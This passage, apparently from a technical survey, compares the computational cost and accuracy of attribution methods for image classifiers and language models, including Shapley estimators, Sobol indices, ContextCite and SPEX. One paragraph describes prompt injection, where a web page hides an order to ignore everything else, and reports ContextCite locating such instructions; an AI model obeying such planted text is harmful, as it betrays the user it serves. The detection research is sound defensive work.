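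Keeping a label also takes far fewer pixels than keeping the model's confidence in it. In a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. The complete set raised the confidence to 0.76. To lower it to 0.6, the search had to add what Kelly and Chockler call adjustment pixels until 82% of the photograph was visible. On average across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image, but matching the original confidence took about 53%. The figures for LIME were 14% and 54%.

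The feature $x_3$ in the three-feature model is analogous to an adjustment pixel. Removing it lowers the output from 1.5 to 1, so it isn't needed for an output of at least 1.

Sufficient sets are less helpful when a label means that something is absent. A brain scan with no visible tumour has no small region that makes it healthy, and if the classifier also labels a blank image "healthy", the explanation under Chockler and colleagues' definition is the empty set. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead look for an edit that would change the label. They use ReX to explain a similar scan that the classifier labels as diseased, then gradually shift pixels in a small area of the healthy scan towards the values in that explanation. If the label changes to "tumour", the edit is sufficient to change the classifier's output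 for this scan, though it need not look like a real tumour.

### Why the methods disagree about $x_3$

Part of the disagreement about $x_3$ comes from the formulas. The effects of $x_1$ (0 or 1) and $x_3$ (always 0.5) have the same average, so their Shapley values are equal. Sobol indices average the squared effects, which gives 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_3$. They therefore rank a feature with occasional large effects above one with a steady moderate effect.

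The zero that responsibility gives to $x_3$ has a different origin, since responsibility explains a decision while the other two methods were explaining a score. If they explain the same decision, they also give $x_3$ a zero. The table shows the scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ for the raw output, for the decision "at least 1", and for the lender's rule of rejecting anyone above 1.2:

| Method | Raw output | At least 1 | Above 1.2 |
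|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.8 |
| Responsibility | Not defined | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.2 moves $x_3$ from last place to first under every method. At a threshold of 1, either debt mark is enough without the job field, but at 1.2 the job field is required, along with at least one debt mark. The rejected applicant's explanation should use the 1.2 threshold because the lender applied it to her.

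## How many forward passes each method needs

The computation behind an explanation is roughly the number of times the explainer runs the model, multiplied by the cost of one run. People often say that perturbation methods scale badly with input size, but "input size" can mean any of these:

- the raw length of the input, such as the number of pixels in a photograph
- the number of features $d$ that the explainer keeps or removes
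- the cost of one forward pass.

The analyst can choose different values of $d$ for the same raw length, for example by cutting 224 by 224 pixels into 49 squares or 196. This choice changes the number of runs, but every run processes the whole image. The time a run takes depends on the model and usually on the raw length. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, ran the same explanation method with the same number of masks on ResNet50, which classifies a picture, and on YOLOv4, which finds and labels the objects in it. An explanation took about 1 second for ResNet50 and 34 seconds for YOLOv4, though on different graphics cards.

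### Counting the runs

In this table, $N$ is a number that the analyst chooses, such as the number of random masks:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | $N$ | $N$ |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| Occlusion | $d + 1$ | 0 |
| RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | $N$ | 0 |
| Sobol indices | $N(d + 2)$ | 0 |
| ReX | At most on the order of $2^s n P$ | 0 |
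| Exact Shapley values, general model | $2^d$ | 0 |

These counts assume one fixed replacement value per feature.

Sobol indices require forward passes on the two matrices of random masks, $A$ and $B$, and on the $d$ copies of $A$, each with one column exchanged. Computing only the total indices would save $N$ passes, because their formula does not use the outputs for $B$. The signed variant adds $d + 1$ passes for the occlusion scores.

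Chockler and colleagues prove the bound for ReX, which searches for sufficient sets of pixels. Here $s$ is the number of pieces in each cut, $n$ the number of pixels and $P$ the number of random starting partitions. With ReX's default settings and a 224 by 224 image, $2^s n P$ is about 16 million, but the search normally stops far earlier because it refines only the smallest combination of rectangles that keeps the label. If one rectangle were enough at every stage and all cuts were equal, seven cuts would reduce the image to pieces of fewer than 10 pixels, and all 20 partitions would take about 2,000 runs. Extracting the final set adds more runs because the printed algorithm runs the classifier after adding each pixel. It adds about 1,700 for a set that covers 3.3% of the image, which is ReX's average for ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs.

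### Why one backward pass covers every input

An explainer that can only run forward passes has to nudge each of the $d$ inputs separately to measure the output's slope with respect to it. This takes $d + 1$ runs, including one on the unchanged input. A backward pass finds all the slopes together because it starts from the output, a single number, and works back through the layers.

Suppose that a layer calculates each of its outputs $y_k$ as a weighted sum of its inputs $x_j$. The chain rule converts the slopes for the layer's outputs into slopes for its inputs:

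$$y_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \sum_k w_{kj}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_k}.$$

Both formulas use every weight once. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs therefore needs 500,000 multiplications in each direction. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, whether the model has three inputs or 150,000. Training takes more computation because it also requires the slope for every weight, which an explanation doesn't need. The backward pass needs extra memory because the program has to keep the layers' intermediate results from the forward pass.

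Gradient methods need fewer passes than RISE to explain one output, but they require a new backward pass for every class. A forward pass through an ImageNet classifier returns scores for all 1,000 classes, so RISE can use the same 8,000 masked runs to draw a map for each class.

Integrated gradients can also take more compute than a perturbation method. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, averaging over 50 points takes as much as 100 forward passes. Occlusion on a grid of 49 squares takes 50 forward passes.

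### Waiting time and computation

Fel and colleagues timed several methods on ResNet50 in 2021, using one Nvidia Tesla P100 graphics card:

| Method | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.015 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 0.031 |
| Sobol indices, 3,936 runs | 6.381 |
| RISE, 8,000 runs | 13.19 |
| Extremal perturbations | 26.48 |

These times are now mainly of historical interest, but they follow the pass counts closely. Sobol indices and RISE both took about 1.6 milliseconds per run.

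Sobol indices needed 3,936 forward passes and the plain gradient needed one forward and one backward pass, yet Sobol indices took only about 200 times as long. This is probably because the GPU processed 64 masked images at once. Methods that choose all their masks in advance can process them in batches like this, but extremal perturbations have to run their steps one after another because each step adjusts the mask from the previous one.

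Running masks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Eight cards could in principle finish RISE's 8,000 runs in under 2 seconds, but they would do the same total work as one card does in 13 seconds. An API provider that charges by the query would still charge for all 8,000.

Timings also depend on the software. In Novello and colleagues' tests, a saliency map took 0.36 seconds and gradient times input took 0.023 seconds, although both require one forward and one backward pass. Pass counts are a better guide to how long a method will take on another machine.

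The amount of computation also depends on what the explanation is for. On Chockler and colleagues' hardware, Grad-CAM produced a map almost instantly, while LIME and ReX took about 4 seconds and RISE about 10. Using the map to find a set of pixels sufficient for the model to give the same label brought the total to about 4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 6 for ReX. A gradient method can rank the pixels with little computation, but confirming that a set is sufficient still takes forward passes.

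### Speed against resolution

The number of runs depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides an image. For 224 by 224 pixels, the counts are:

| Features | Size of each in pixels | Occlusion | Sobol indices, $N = 32$ | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid | 32 by 32 | 50 | 1,632 | $2^{49}$ |
| 11 by 11 grid | About 20 by 20 | 122 | 3,936 | $2^{121}$ |
| 14 by 14 grid | 16 by 16 | 197 | 6,336 | $2^{196}$ |
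| Single pixels | 1 by 1 | 50,177 | 1,605,696 | $2^{50176}$ |

At 1.6 milliseconds per run, single-pixel occlusion would take about 80 seconds and single-pixel Sobol indices about 43 minutes. With the 7 by 7 grid, occlusion takes 0.08 seconds and Sobol indices take 2.6 seconds, but all 1,024 pixels in a square share one score. Halving the width of the squares quadruples their number, so it roughly quadruples the runs for both methods.

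One compromise is to start with a coarse grid and refine only the highest-scoring squares. Occlusion on a 28 by 28 grid takes 785 runs. Starting with 49 squares and dividing each of the top five into 16 takes 130 runs and gives the same resolution in those five squares. ReX saves runs in a similar way. With occlusion, however, the first stage can miss redundant squares.

The analyst can also reduce $N$, though the maps get somewhat worse. On the 11 by 11 grid, $N = 4$ takes 492 runs. With that many runs, Fel and colleagues' Sobol maps had a deletion score of 0.151 on ResNet50, compared with 0.121 for 3,936 runs (lower is better). They call 0.151 competitive. It is much better than the 0.235 for removing pixels at random, but worse than the 0.141 that Grad-CAM reached with far less computation.

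### When exact Shapley values are possible

At 1.6 milliseconds per run, exact Shapley values would take under a minute for 15 features, about 28 minutes for 20 and more than 28,000 years for 49. Any exact method that relies only on the model's outputs must run the model on every mask. Every masked output has a non-zero weight in the calculation, so two models that differ on a single mask have different Shapley values, but a method that skipped that mask would return the same values for both.

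Knowing how the model works doesn't always make the calculation feasible. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) shows this by turning Shapley values into a count. Let $M$ be a model that returns 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with $d$ yes-or-no features and all inputs equally likely. The Shapley values for an input $x$ add up to $M(x)$ minus the average output, so

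$$\text{number of inputs that get a ``yes''} = 2^d\Bigl(M(x) - \sum_i \phi_i\Bigr).$$

For example, if the model rejects anyone with a missed payment or a court order, an applicant with only the missed payment has Shapley values of 3/8 and −1/8, which add up to 1/4. The formula gives $4 \times (1 - 1/4) = 3$, which matches the number of rejections among the four possible files.

Anyone who could quickly calculate exact Shapley values for every logical formula could also count the inputs that satisfy each formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, so under widely held assumptions no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the formula's length. Exact Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for circuits that are both decomposable (the parts that feed an "and" share no features) and deterministic (the parts that feed an "or" are never true together). If a circuit lacks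 either property, computing them can be #P-hard.

Decision trees are the most useful exception. With a fixed baseline, a program can compute Shapley values for each leaf of a tree and add them up, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. In a tree of depth 4, each leaf depends on at most four features, so each leaf needs at most 16 combinations, however many columns the table has. The program has to read the tree's structure, so someone who can only send queries to a tree-based model can't use this method.

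The choice of replacement values also affects the amount of computation. According to *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), the difficulty of calculating exact SHAP values depends on the assumed data distribution as well as on the model. The task is #P-hard if the explainer takes its conditional averages from the rows of an actual dataset. The paper concludes that, in this setting, no repair to an existing tree algorithm could make it both exact and fast for all decision trees. Conditional sampling therefore takes more computation than marginal sampling, even for models that are otherwise easy to explain.

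### Sampling error

With more than about 20 features, it is usually only practical to run the model on a sample of the masks. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Suppose that, in the three-feature model, half of $N$ random masks keep $x_1$ and half remove it, and the explainer calculates the difference between the two groups' average outputs. The true difference is 0.5, and the standard error is about $0.87/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.09 with 100 masks and 0.04 with 400. The error arises because the other two features also vary, and by chance they may be present more often in one group than the other.

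The square root also means that a fixed sample size becomes less adequate as the number of features grows. Consider a model that simply adds up $d$ features, each worth $1/d$. If the masks keep each feature half of the time, the standard error of a score, as a fraction of the true effect, is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} .$$

RISE needs about 4,900 masks for a 10% error with 49 squares and 19,600 with 196. With 4,900 masks on the finer grid, its error would double to 20%. Occlusion would find every effect in this model exactly with $d + 1$ runs, because the model has no interactions to average over.

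Fel and colleagues tested how quickly maps settle down as the number of runs increases. They explained 500 ImageNet photographs using EfficientNet, an image classifier, and a 7 by 7 grid. For each method, they compared maps from smaller samples with that method's own map from 10,000 runs. The rank correlations were:

| Runs | Sobol indices | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

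The result for RISE after 7,000 runs suggests that even 10,000 were not enough for a stable ranking. RISE maps from the recommended 8,000 masks may therefore rank regions differently when the user repeats the calculation. The test measures stability rather than accuracy, because the reference map came from the same method. It may also overstate the stability of Sobol indices, because their masks come from a fixed sequence and a short calculation could use many of the same masks as the long one.

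Novello and colleagues reduce the number of runs further with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. Their method runs the model on randomly masked inputs and gives a patch a high score if the outputs with the patch are distributed differently from the outputs without it. Every run contributes to every patch's score. They state that Sobol indices need $d + 2$ times as many runs for the error to shrink at the same rate.

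That comparison concerns how fast the errors shrink, not how large they are, and the two methods measure different things. The model $|x_1 - x_2|$ outputs 0 half of the time and 1 half of the time, whether or not $x_1$ is present. Each feature therefore has an HSIC score of 0 but a total Sobol index of 1. Novello and colleagues' method can recover such effects by also scoring pairs of patches, which takes no extra runs of the model, even though a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, more than the 8.2 for the most important single patch.

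They tested the method on ResNet50 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion score in this table reverses the deletion test by adding pixels to a blank image, so higher is better:

| Method | Seconds | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 runs | 0.96 | 0.106 | 0.470 |
| HSIC, 1,536 runs | 1.67 | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.10 | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| Sobol indices | 5.25 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
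| LIME | 6.48 | 0.186 | 0.472 |
| RISE | 8.43 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.02 | 0.138 | 0.386 |

HSIC has the best deletion scores and takes about as long as integrated gradients, but RISE does clearly better on insertion. Doubling the number of HSIC runs hardly changed either score. With YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for KernelSHAP, each with 5,000 samples. On that model, HSIC had the worst deletion score of the three but the best insertion score.

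### Paired masks and better estimates

Estimators of Shapley values differ in how many features' scores each model run helps estimate. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes the trade-off. A simple estimator runs the model with and without one feature and takes the difference. This keeps the random error small, but each difference is used for only one feature's score. A second estimator uses every output for every feature's score, but its error depends on the size of the outputs. Adding 100 to all of a model's outputs would make this second estimator much noisier, although the true Shapley values would not change.

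KernelSHAP also uses every output for every feature, but it fits a linear model to them, so its error depends on how far the black-box model is from linear. For the model that adds up 49 equal features, KernelSHAP is exact once the masks are varied enough to determine all the coefficients. That can take as few as 50 runs, whereas the difference between two averages was still off by 10% after 4,900.

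#### Running each mask with its opposite

Paired sampling runs each random mask along with its complement, which keeps only the features that the first mask removes, so each feature is present in exactly half of the runs. In the three-feature model, the output is 1 when only $x_1$ is kept and 1.5 when only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are kept. The output is 0 for the empty input and 1.5 for the complete input, so $x_1$ raises the output by 1 when it is added first and by 0 when it is added last. The average, 0.5, is its exact Shapley value.

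Averaging the first and last effects works for this model because its features interact only in pairs. If a mask flips both members of a pair, their joint term stays the same and cancels when the explainer subtracts one output from the other. The method fails for the model that returns 1 if at least one of three features is present, where it gives 0.5 instead of the correct 1/3.

*PolySHAP* (2026) shows that pairing helps more generally, because KernelSHAP with paired masks gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that includes a term for every pair of features. Pairing therefore saves the time needed to fit the larger regression, which *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes grows with the square of the number of terms. For 49 features, adding all pairs increases the number of terms from 49 to 1,225, which makes the regression take about 625 times as long for the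 same masks.

Pairing each mask with its complement doesn't always reduce the error, since each pair takes two runs that could have gone to two unrelated masks. *Adalina* (2026) proves for its own estimator that, with the same number of runs, pairing reduces the error only if the product of the pair's two outputs is positive on average. Otherwise, pairing can increase the error.

#### Choosing masks by leverage

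Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, improve on KernelSHAP by changing how often it draws masks of each size. KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to their weights in its regression, so with 49 features it is 12.5 times as likely to draw a mask that keeps one feature as a mask that keeps 24. Musco and Witter instead use leverage scores, which measure how much a data point can influence a regression. For Shapley values, this means the explainer first picks the number of features to keep, with every number from 1 to $d - 1$ equally likely, and then picks a random set of that size.

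Musco and Witter prove that a number of runs roughly proportional to $d \log d$ is enough for a regression nearly as good as one on all $2^d$ masks. The guarantee limits the error in the scores as a whole, not the percentage error in each score, which they show is NP-hard to keep small in general. It is weaker for models that are far from linear.

They tested the method, Leverage SHAP, on eight datasets. They used tree-based models so that they could calculate the exact values for comparison. This table shows the mean error for three of the datasets, with ten runs per feature. The error is the squared distance from the exact scores, divided by the squared size of those scores:

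| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Optimized KernelSHAP pairs its masks and avoids drawing the same one twice. On Adult and Communities, these changes reduced the error by a larger factor than then switching to leverage scores did. Across all eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of optimized KernelSHAP. The table shows squared errors, so 0.014 means a typical error of about 12% of the scores' overall size, and 0.118 means about 34%.

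Leverage scores may not be best for every estimator. The optimal rule in *Adalina* favours very small and very large sets, but less strongly than KernelSHAP does.

#### Correcting a simpler model

Witter and colleagues start by fitting a simple model $g$ to the masked outputs. They choose a kind of model whose Shapley values they can calculate exactly, such as a collection of decision trees. They then estimate the Shapley values of what $g$ gets wrong and add the two together:

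$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

The first term has no sampling error of its own, so only the correction is noisy, and the correction is small if $g$ imitates the model well. Fitting $g$ on one part of the sample and calculating the correction on another keeps the estimate unbiased.

In their tests on eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than that of Permutation SHAP, which adds features in random orders, up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's, and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But the tree-based version needs enough runs to learn a good imitation, and with few runs it does worse than KernelSHAP. If $g$ is linear and the explainer uses the whole sample for both steps, the correction is zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP.

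### Moving the cost to training

All of these estimators must be rerun from scratch for each new input. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead trains a second neural network to predict the Shapley values. Training requires many masked runs of the original model, but the second network can then estimate the values for a new input in a single forward pass.

Training an explainer saves computation only if the user needs enough explanations. Suppose training takes as much computation as 10 million runs of the original model, and KernelSHAP needs 2,000 runs per explanation. The trained explainer then requires less total computation after about 5,000 explanations. A bank that has to explain every rejection could easily reach that number, but a researcher who wants to understand one strange prediction would not. If the bank retrains its model, it also has to retrain the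 explainer.

A trained explainer's scores also rest on weaker evidence than KernelSHAP's. KernelSHAP computes its scores from interventions on the input being explained, while a trained explainer predicts them based on interventions on other inputs. Those predictions may be wrong for an applicant unlike those in the training set. The user can check the effect of the highest-scored field by running the original model twice, once on the applicant's file and once with that field replaced.

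## Explaining language models with long prompts

People often give a language model a long document and ask a question about it. Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease of 10,000 tokens in 100 sentences and asks when it ends. The model answers "June 2031", and the tenant wants to know which part of the lease led to that answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attribution that the tenant might want. Contributive attribution finds the parts of the text that caused the model's answer. Corroborative attribution finds the parts that support the answer, and is the aim of most methods for making models cite their sources. The two differ when the model misreads something. If it took the date from a clause about a rent review, that clause contributed to the answer without supporting it. Removing parts of the lease and running the model again provides evidence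 about contribution.

### Turning an answer into a number

The explainer first needs a number to track. If it has access to the model's probabilities, it can keep the original answer fixed and calculate how probable that answer is after each change to the prompt. With $C$ for the document, $Q$ for the question and $r_1, \dots, r_T$ for the tokens of the answer $R$, the probability is

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

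If the model gives "June" a probability of 0.97, and "2031" a probability of 0.99 after "June", the answer has a probability of 0.96. If removing sentence 12 lowers the answer's probability to 0.02, its log-probability falls by $\ln(0.96/0.02)$, or about 3.9. A single forward pass returns all the token probabilities, because the answer is already known and the model doesn't have to generate it. The explainer can also score one sentence of a longer answer, given the sentences before it.

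This measure reflects the wording of an answer as well as its content. The probability of "June 2031" may fall because the model has become more likely to write "30 June 2031", which gives the tenant the same information.

Many services return only text, and some return log-probabilities only for text that the model has just generated, so a user can't obtain the probability of a fixed answer. The explainer then has to have the model generate a new answer and measure how similar it is to the original. It can, for example, compare the answers' embeddings, but "June 2031" and "June 2032" may have very similar embeddings even though the difference matters a lot to the tenant.

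Another way is to have a second language model grade each new answer, but its grades can be erratic. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) gives an example of two answers that mean the same to a human reader but received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 from the grading model over ten runs each.

### Noise from sampled answers

Generating new answers also adds noise, because a language model usually samples its words at random. Suppose the model answers "June 2031" in 80% of runs on the full lease and in 70% of runs without a certain sentence. Measuring this difference with a standard error of 0.05 requires about 150 answers from each version of the lease. Testing all 100 sentences this way takes about 15,000 generated answers, while the fixed-answer measure takes 101 forward passes.

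Some services let the user set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. The model then nearly always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the noise but hides small effects, because the answer stays "June 2031" whether its probability is 80% or 70%.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose a method for services that return only text:

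1. Run the original prompt several times and compute an embedding of each answer.
2. Replace one token with a close neighbour, meaning a token with a similar embedding, and collect another set of answers.
3. Calculate how similar the original answers are to one another, which shows how much they vary by chance.
4. Calculate how similar the new answers are to the original ones.
5. Compare the two sets of similarities, and report the size of the difference and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the swap had no effect.
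6. Repeat this for several neighbours and average the results.

In one illustration, a user asks for legal advice, and the answers depend on the name of the person involved, which should be irrelevant. The method measures the effect of swapping a token for a similar one, so it may give a low score to a word that matters but has a near-synonym.

With three neighbours and 20 answers for each, a prompt of 50 tokens requires generating about 3,000 answers. If the user treats p-values below 0.05 as findings, two or three of the 50 tokens will probably fall below that threshold by chance. The printed definition of the chance variation in step 3 also includes each answer's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With ten answers and a typical similarity of 0.8, this raises the average to 0.82, so a swap with no effect would seem to lower the similarity slightly. Leaving out these self-comparisons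 avoids the problem.

### Why prompt length counts twice

Removing the tokens of the lease one at a time takes 10,000 runs, and in each run the model processes the other 9,999 tokens, for a total of about 100 million. A lease ten times as long would need ten times as many runs, each on ten times as much text, so the computation would increase at least a hundredfold.

The increase can be larger because of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to those before it. In standard attention, the number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. If attention accounted for most of the computation in a run, explaining a prompt ten times as long would take up to a thousand times as much computation.

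Removing whole sentences helps a great deal. It takes 100 runs on about 9,900 tokens each, or 990,000 tokens in total. At a price of one dollar per million input tokens, explaining the answer would cost about \$1 by sentence and \$100 by token. Patel and colleagues express the cost of removing sources one at a time as proportional to

$$m\,(mL + T)$$

for $m$ sources of $L$ tokens each and an answer of up to $T$ tokens. The number of sources appears twice, so using sentences makes the calculation cheaper without changing how it grows. If the explainer instead always divides the document into 100 parts, however long it is, the cost of reading grows only in proportion to the length (apart from attention), but the parts become larger and the explanation coarser.

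### ContextCite

*ContextCite* reduces the number of runs by assuming that only a few sentences matter to any given statement. It works like LIME with equal weights on all masks, and here a mask deletes each sentence with probability 1/2. The output is the probability $p$ of the original answer. A linear model fitted to $p$ might predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, so the program first converts $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value, and then fits the linear model with the lasso.

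In one example, 32 masks were enough for a document of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 99 runs to determine 98 coefficients and a constant. The lasso can work with fewer because, if only $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, the number of runs required is roughly proportional to $k \log d$. That number roughly doubles if the answer depends on twice as many sentences, but rises only slightly if the document is twice as long.

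Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that an explanation costs 32 times as much as generating the original answer. It can cost less for a long document because the masks delete about half of the text. For the lease, 32 runs of about 5,000 tokens each use 160,000 tokens, which cost 16 cents at the price above. The same runs can explain every statement in a longer answer.

They tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA contains questions about whole Wikipedia articles, which average 166 sentences. HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail contains news articles for the model to summarise. The models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini produced the answers. For each statement, they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. They also checked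 whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random groups of sentences.

With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores from attention, gradients, semantic similarity and removing one sentence at a time. The attention scores came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. The method also produced larger drops than KernelSHAP, especially with few masks.

The sparsity assumption fails when an answer depends on many parts of the text, for example when the answer is a count of how often something occurs. It also holds less well for single words. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic, the scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than sentence scores did on the other datasets. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, and that words depend more strongly on one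 another than sentences do.

The other assumption, that effects add up, fails when the prompt repeats a fact. Suppose the lease states its end date in five places and the model needs to see only one of them. Each mask has a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five, so there is a 36% chance that none of 32 masks does, in which case none of the five sentences seems to matter. Even with unlimited masks, the best linear model would explain only 16% of the variation in the output, compared with 67% if the date appeared twice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend leaving a few masks out of the fit and using them to check its predictions.

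Their experiments with poisoned documents show how such scores can be useful. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore everything else, and a model that reads the page may obey it. In tests of several such attacks, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time. In one exception, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about a town in New York State, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The researchers then found that the model also refused when the attacker's text was absent.

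### Finding combinations of words and sentences

A linear model can't describe features that work only in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" are both negative by themselves, but together they express praise. Methods that give each word a single score mark both as positive and don't show that they belong together.

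SPEX uses the same decomposition of the output as the Sobol indices, also known as a Fourier transform. For 100 sentences it has $2^{100}$ possible terms, far too many to test. SPEX assumes that only a few of them are large, and finds those as follows:

1. Choose a structured set of 256 masks. From the outputs, the explainer can calculate 256 sums, each of which combines many terms.
2. If few terms are large, many of the sums contain only one large term.
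3. To identify it, flip certain features in all the masks, so that kept ones are removed and removed ones are kept, and run the model again. A term changes sign if it involves an odd number of the flipped features.
4. Repeat this with different flips until the pattern of sign changes identifies the term.
5. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave other sums with only one large term, and continue.

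Flipping one feature at a time would identify any term, but would take 100 sets of flips for 100 features. SPEX chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, a technique that engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals, and needs about 33. With three separate sets of masks, the total is approximately

$$3 \times 2^8 \times 5 \log_2 n ,$$

or 25,000 runs for 100 features and 38,000 for 1,000.

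Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, HotpotQA and DROP by using it to predict the model's output for 10,000 random masks per example. On long inputs, its predictions were up to 20% better than those of methods that give each feature a single score. In a HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the group of three that SPEX ranked most important was the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators provided a flat list, which doesn't show how the items combine, and that researchers have tested SPEX on only a few datasets.

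Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model. In a version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found that those two words had a negative effect in combination with "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suspect that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. The result fits this explanation but doesn't show how the model learned the response.

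#### ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by also assuming that important combinations contain smaller important ones. If three sentences matter together, for example, some of the pairs among them should matter too. They tested this assumption on 20 examples from two tasks, using terms found by SPEX. For each large term, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining features also formed a large term. On average, they did more than 80% of the time.

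ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs. These are small trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Trees suit this assumption because they split on one feature first and then on others that matter in combination with it. The program then calculates the Fourier terms from the trees, without running the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tasks.

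| Method | Runs for 100 features | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 in the smallest tests | Separate effects of a few features |
| Removing one at a time | 101 | The effect of each feature with all others present |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | Combinations whose smaller parts also matter |
| SPEX | About 25,000 | Any combinations, if few are large |

ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fitted to the same masks, and the gap widened with more masks. This is consistent with ContextCite's good results, because a linear model can find the sentences that matter most without describing how they interact. For the tenant, 32 runs would probably be enough. Finding out whether two clauses matter only in combination may take a hundred times as many.

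The assumption behind ProxySPEX can fail for double negatives. Suppose the model's output is positive when the review contains both "never" and "fails" or neither, and negative when it contains only one. Neither word has an effect on average, so splitting a tree on either one alone does not improve its fit, although the pair determines the output. SPEX could find this pair, but it fails if there are too many large terms. Kang and colleagues also concede that reading through the combinations by hand can be slow.

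### From sentences to words

Starting with large units and refining only the important ones saves runs on text as it does on images. MExGen, the method of *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), takes this approach. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied it to questions about short Wikipedia passages, with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

1. The model answers the question using only the passage.
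2. The explainer scores each sentence by its effect on the probability of that answer.
3. It selects the sentence with the highest score.
4. It repeats the calculation to score the words of that sentence.

For the lease, removing one unit at a time would take 100 runs for the sentences and another 100 for the tokens of the most important sentence. That is 200 runs instead of 10,000, with the same detail for that sentence.

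This search finds the important words only if they lie in high-scoring sentences. As with images, removing one unit at a time in the first stage can miss redundant units, such as two sentences that both state the end date. Keeping only one sentence is also risky when an answer combines facts from several places, as in HotpotQA.

### Reusing computation and smaller models

The methods so far reduce the number of runs, but other techniques can reduce the computation each run needs. AttriBoT (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) combines several techniques for doing this when scoring sources by removing them one at a time.

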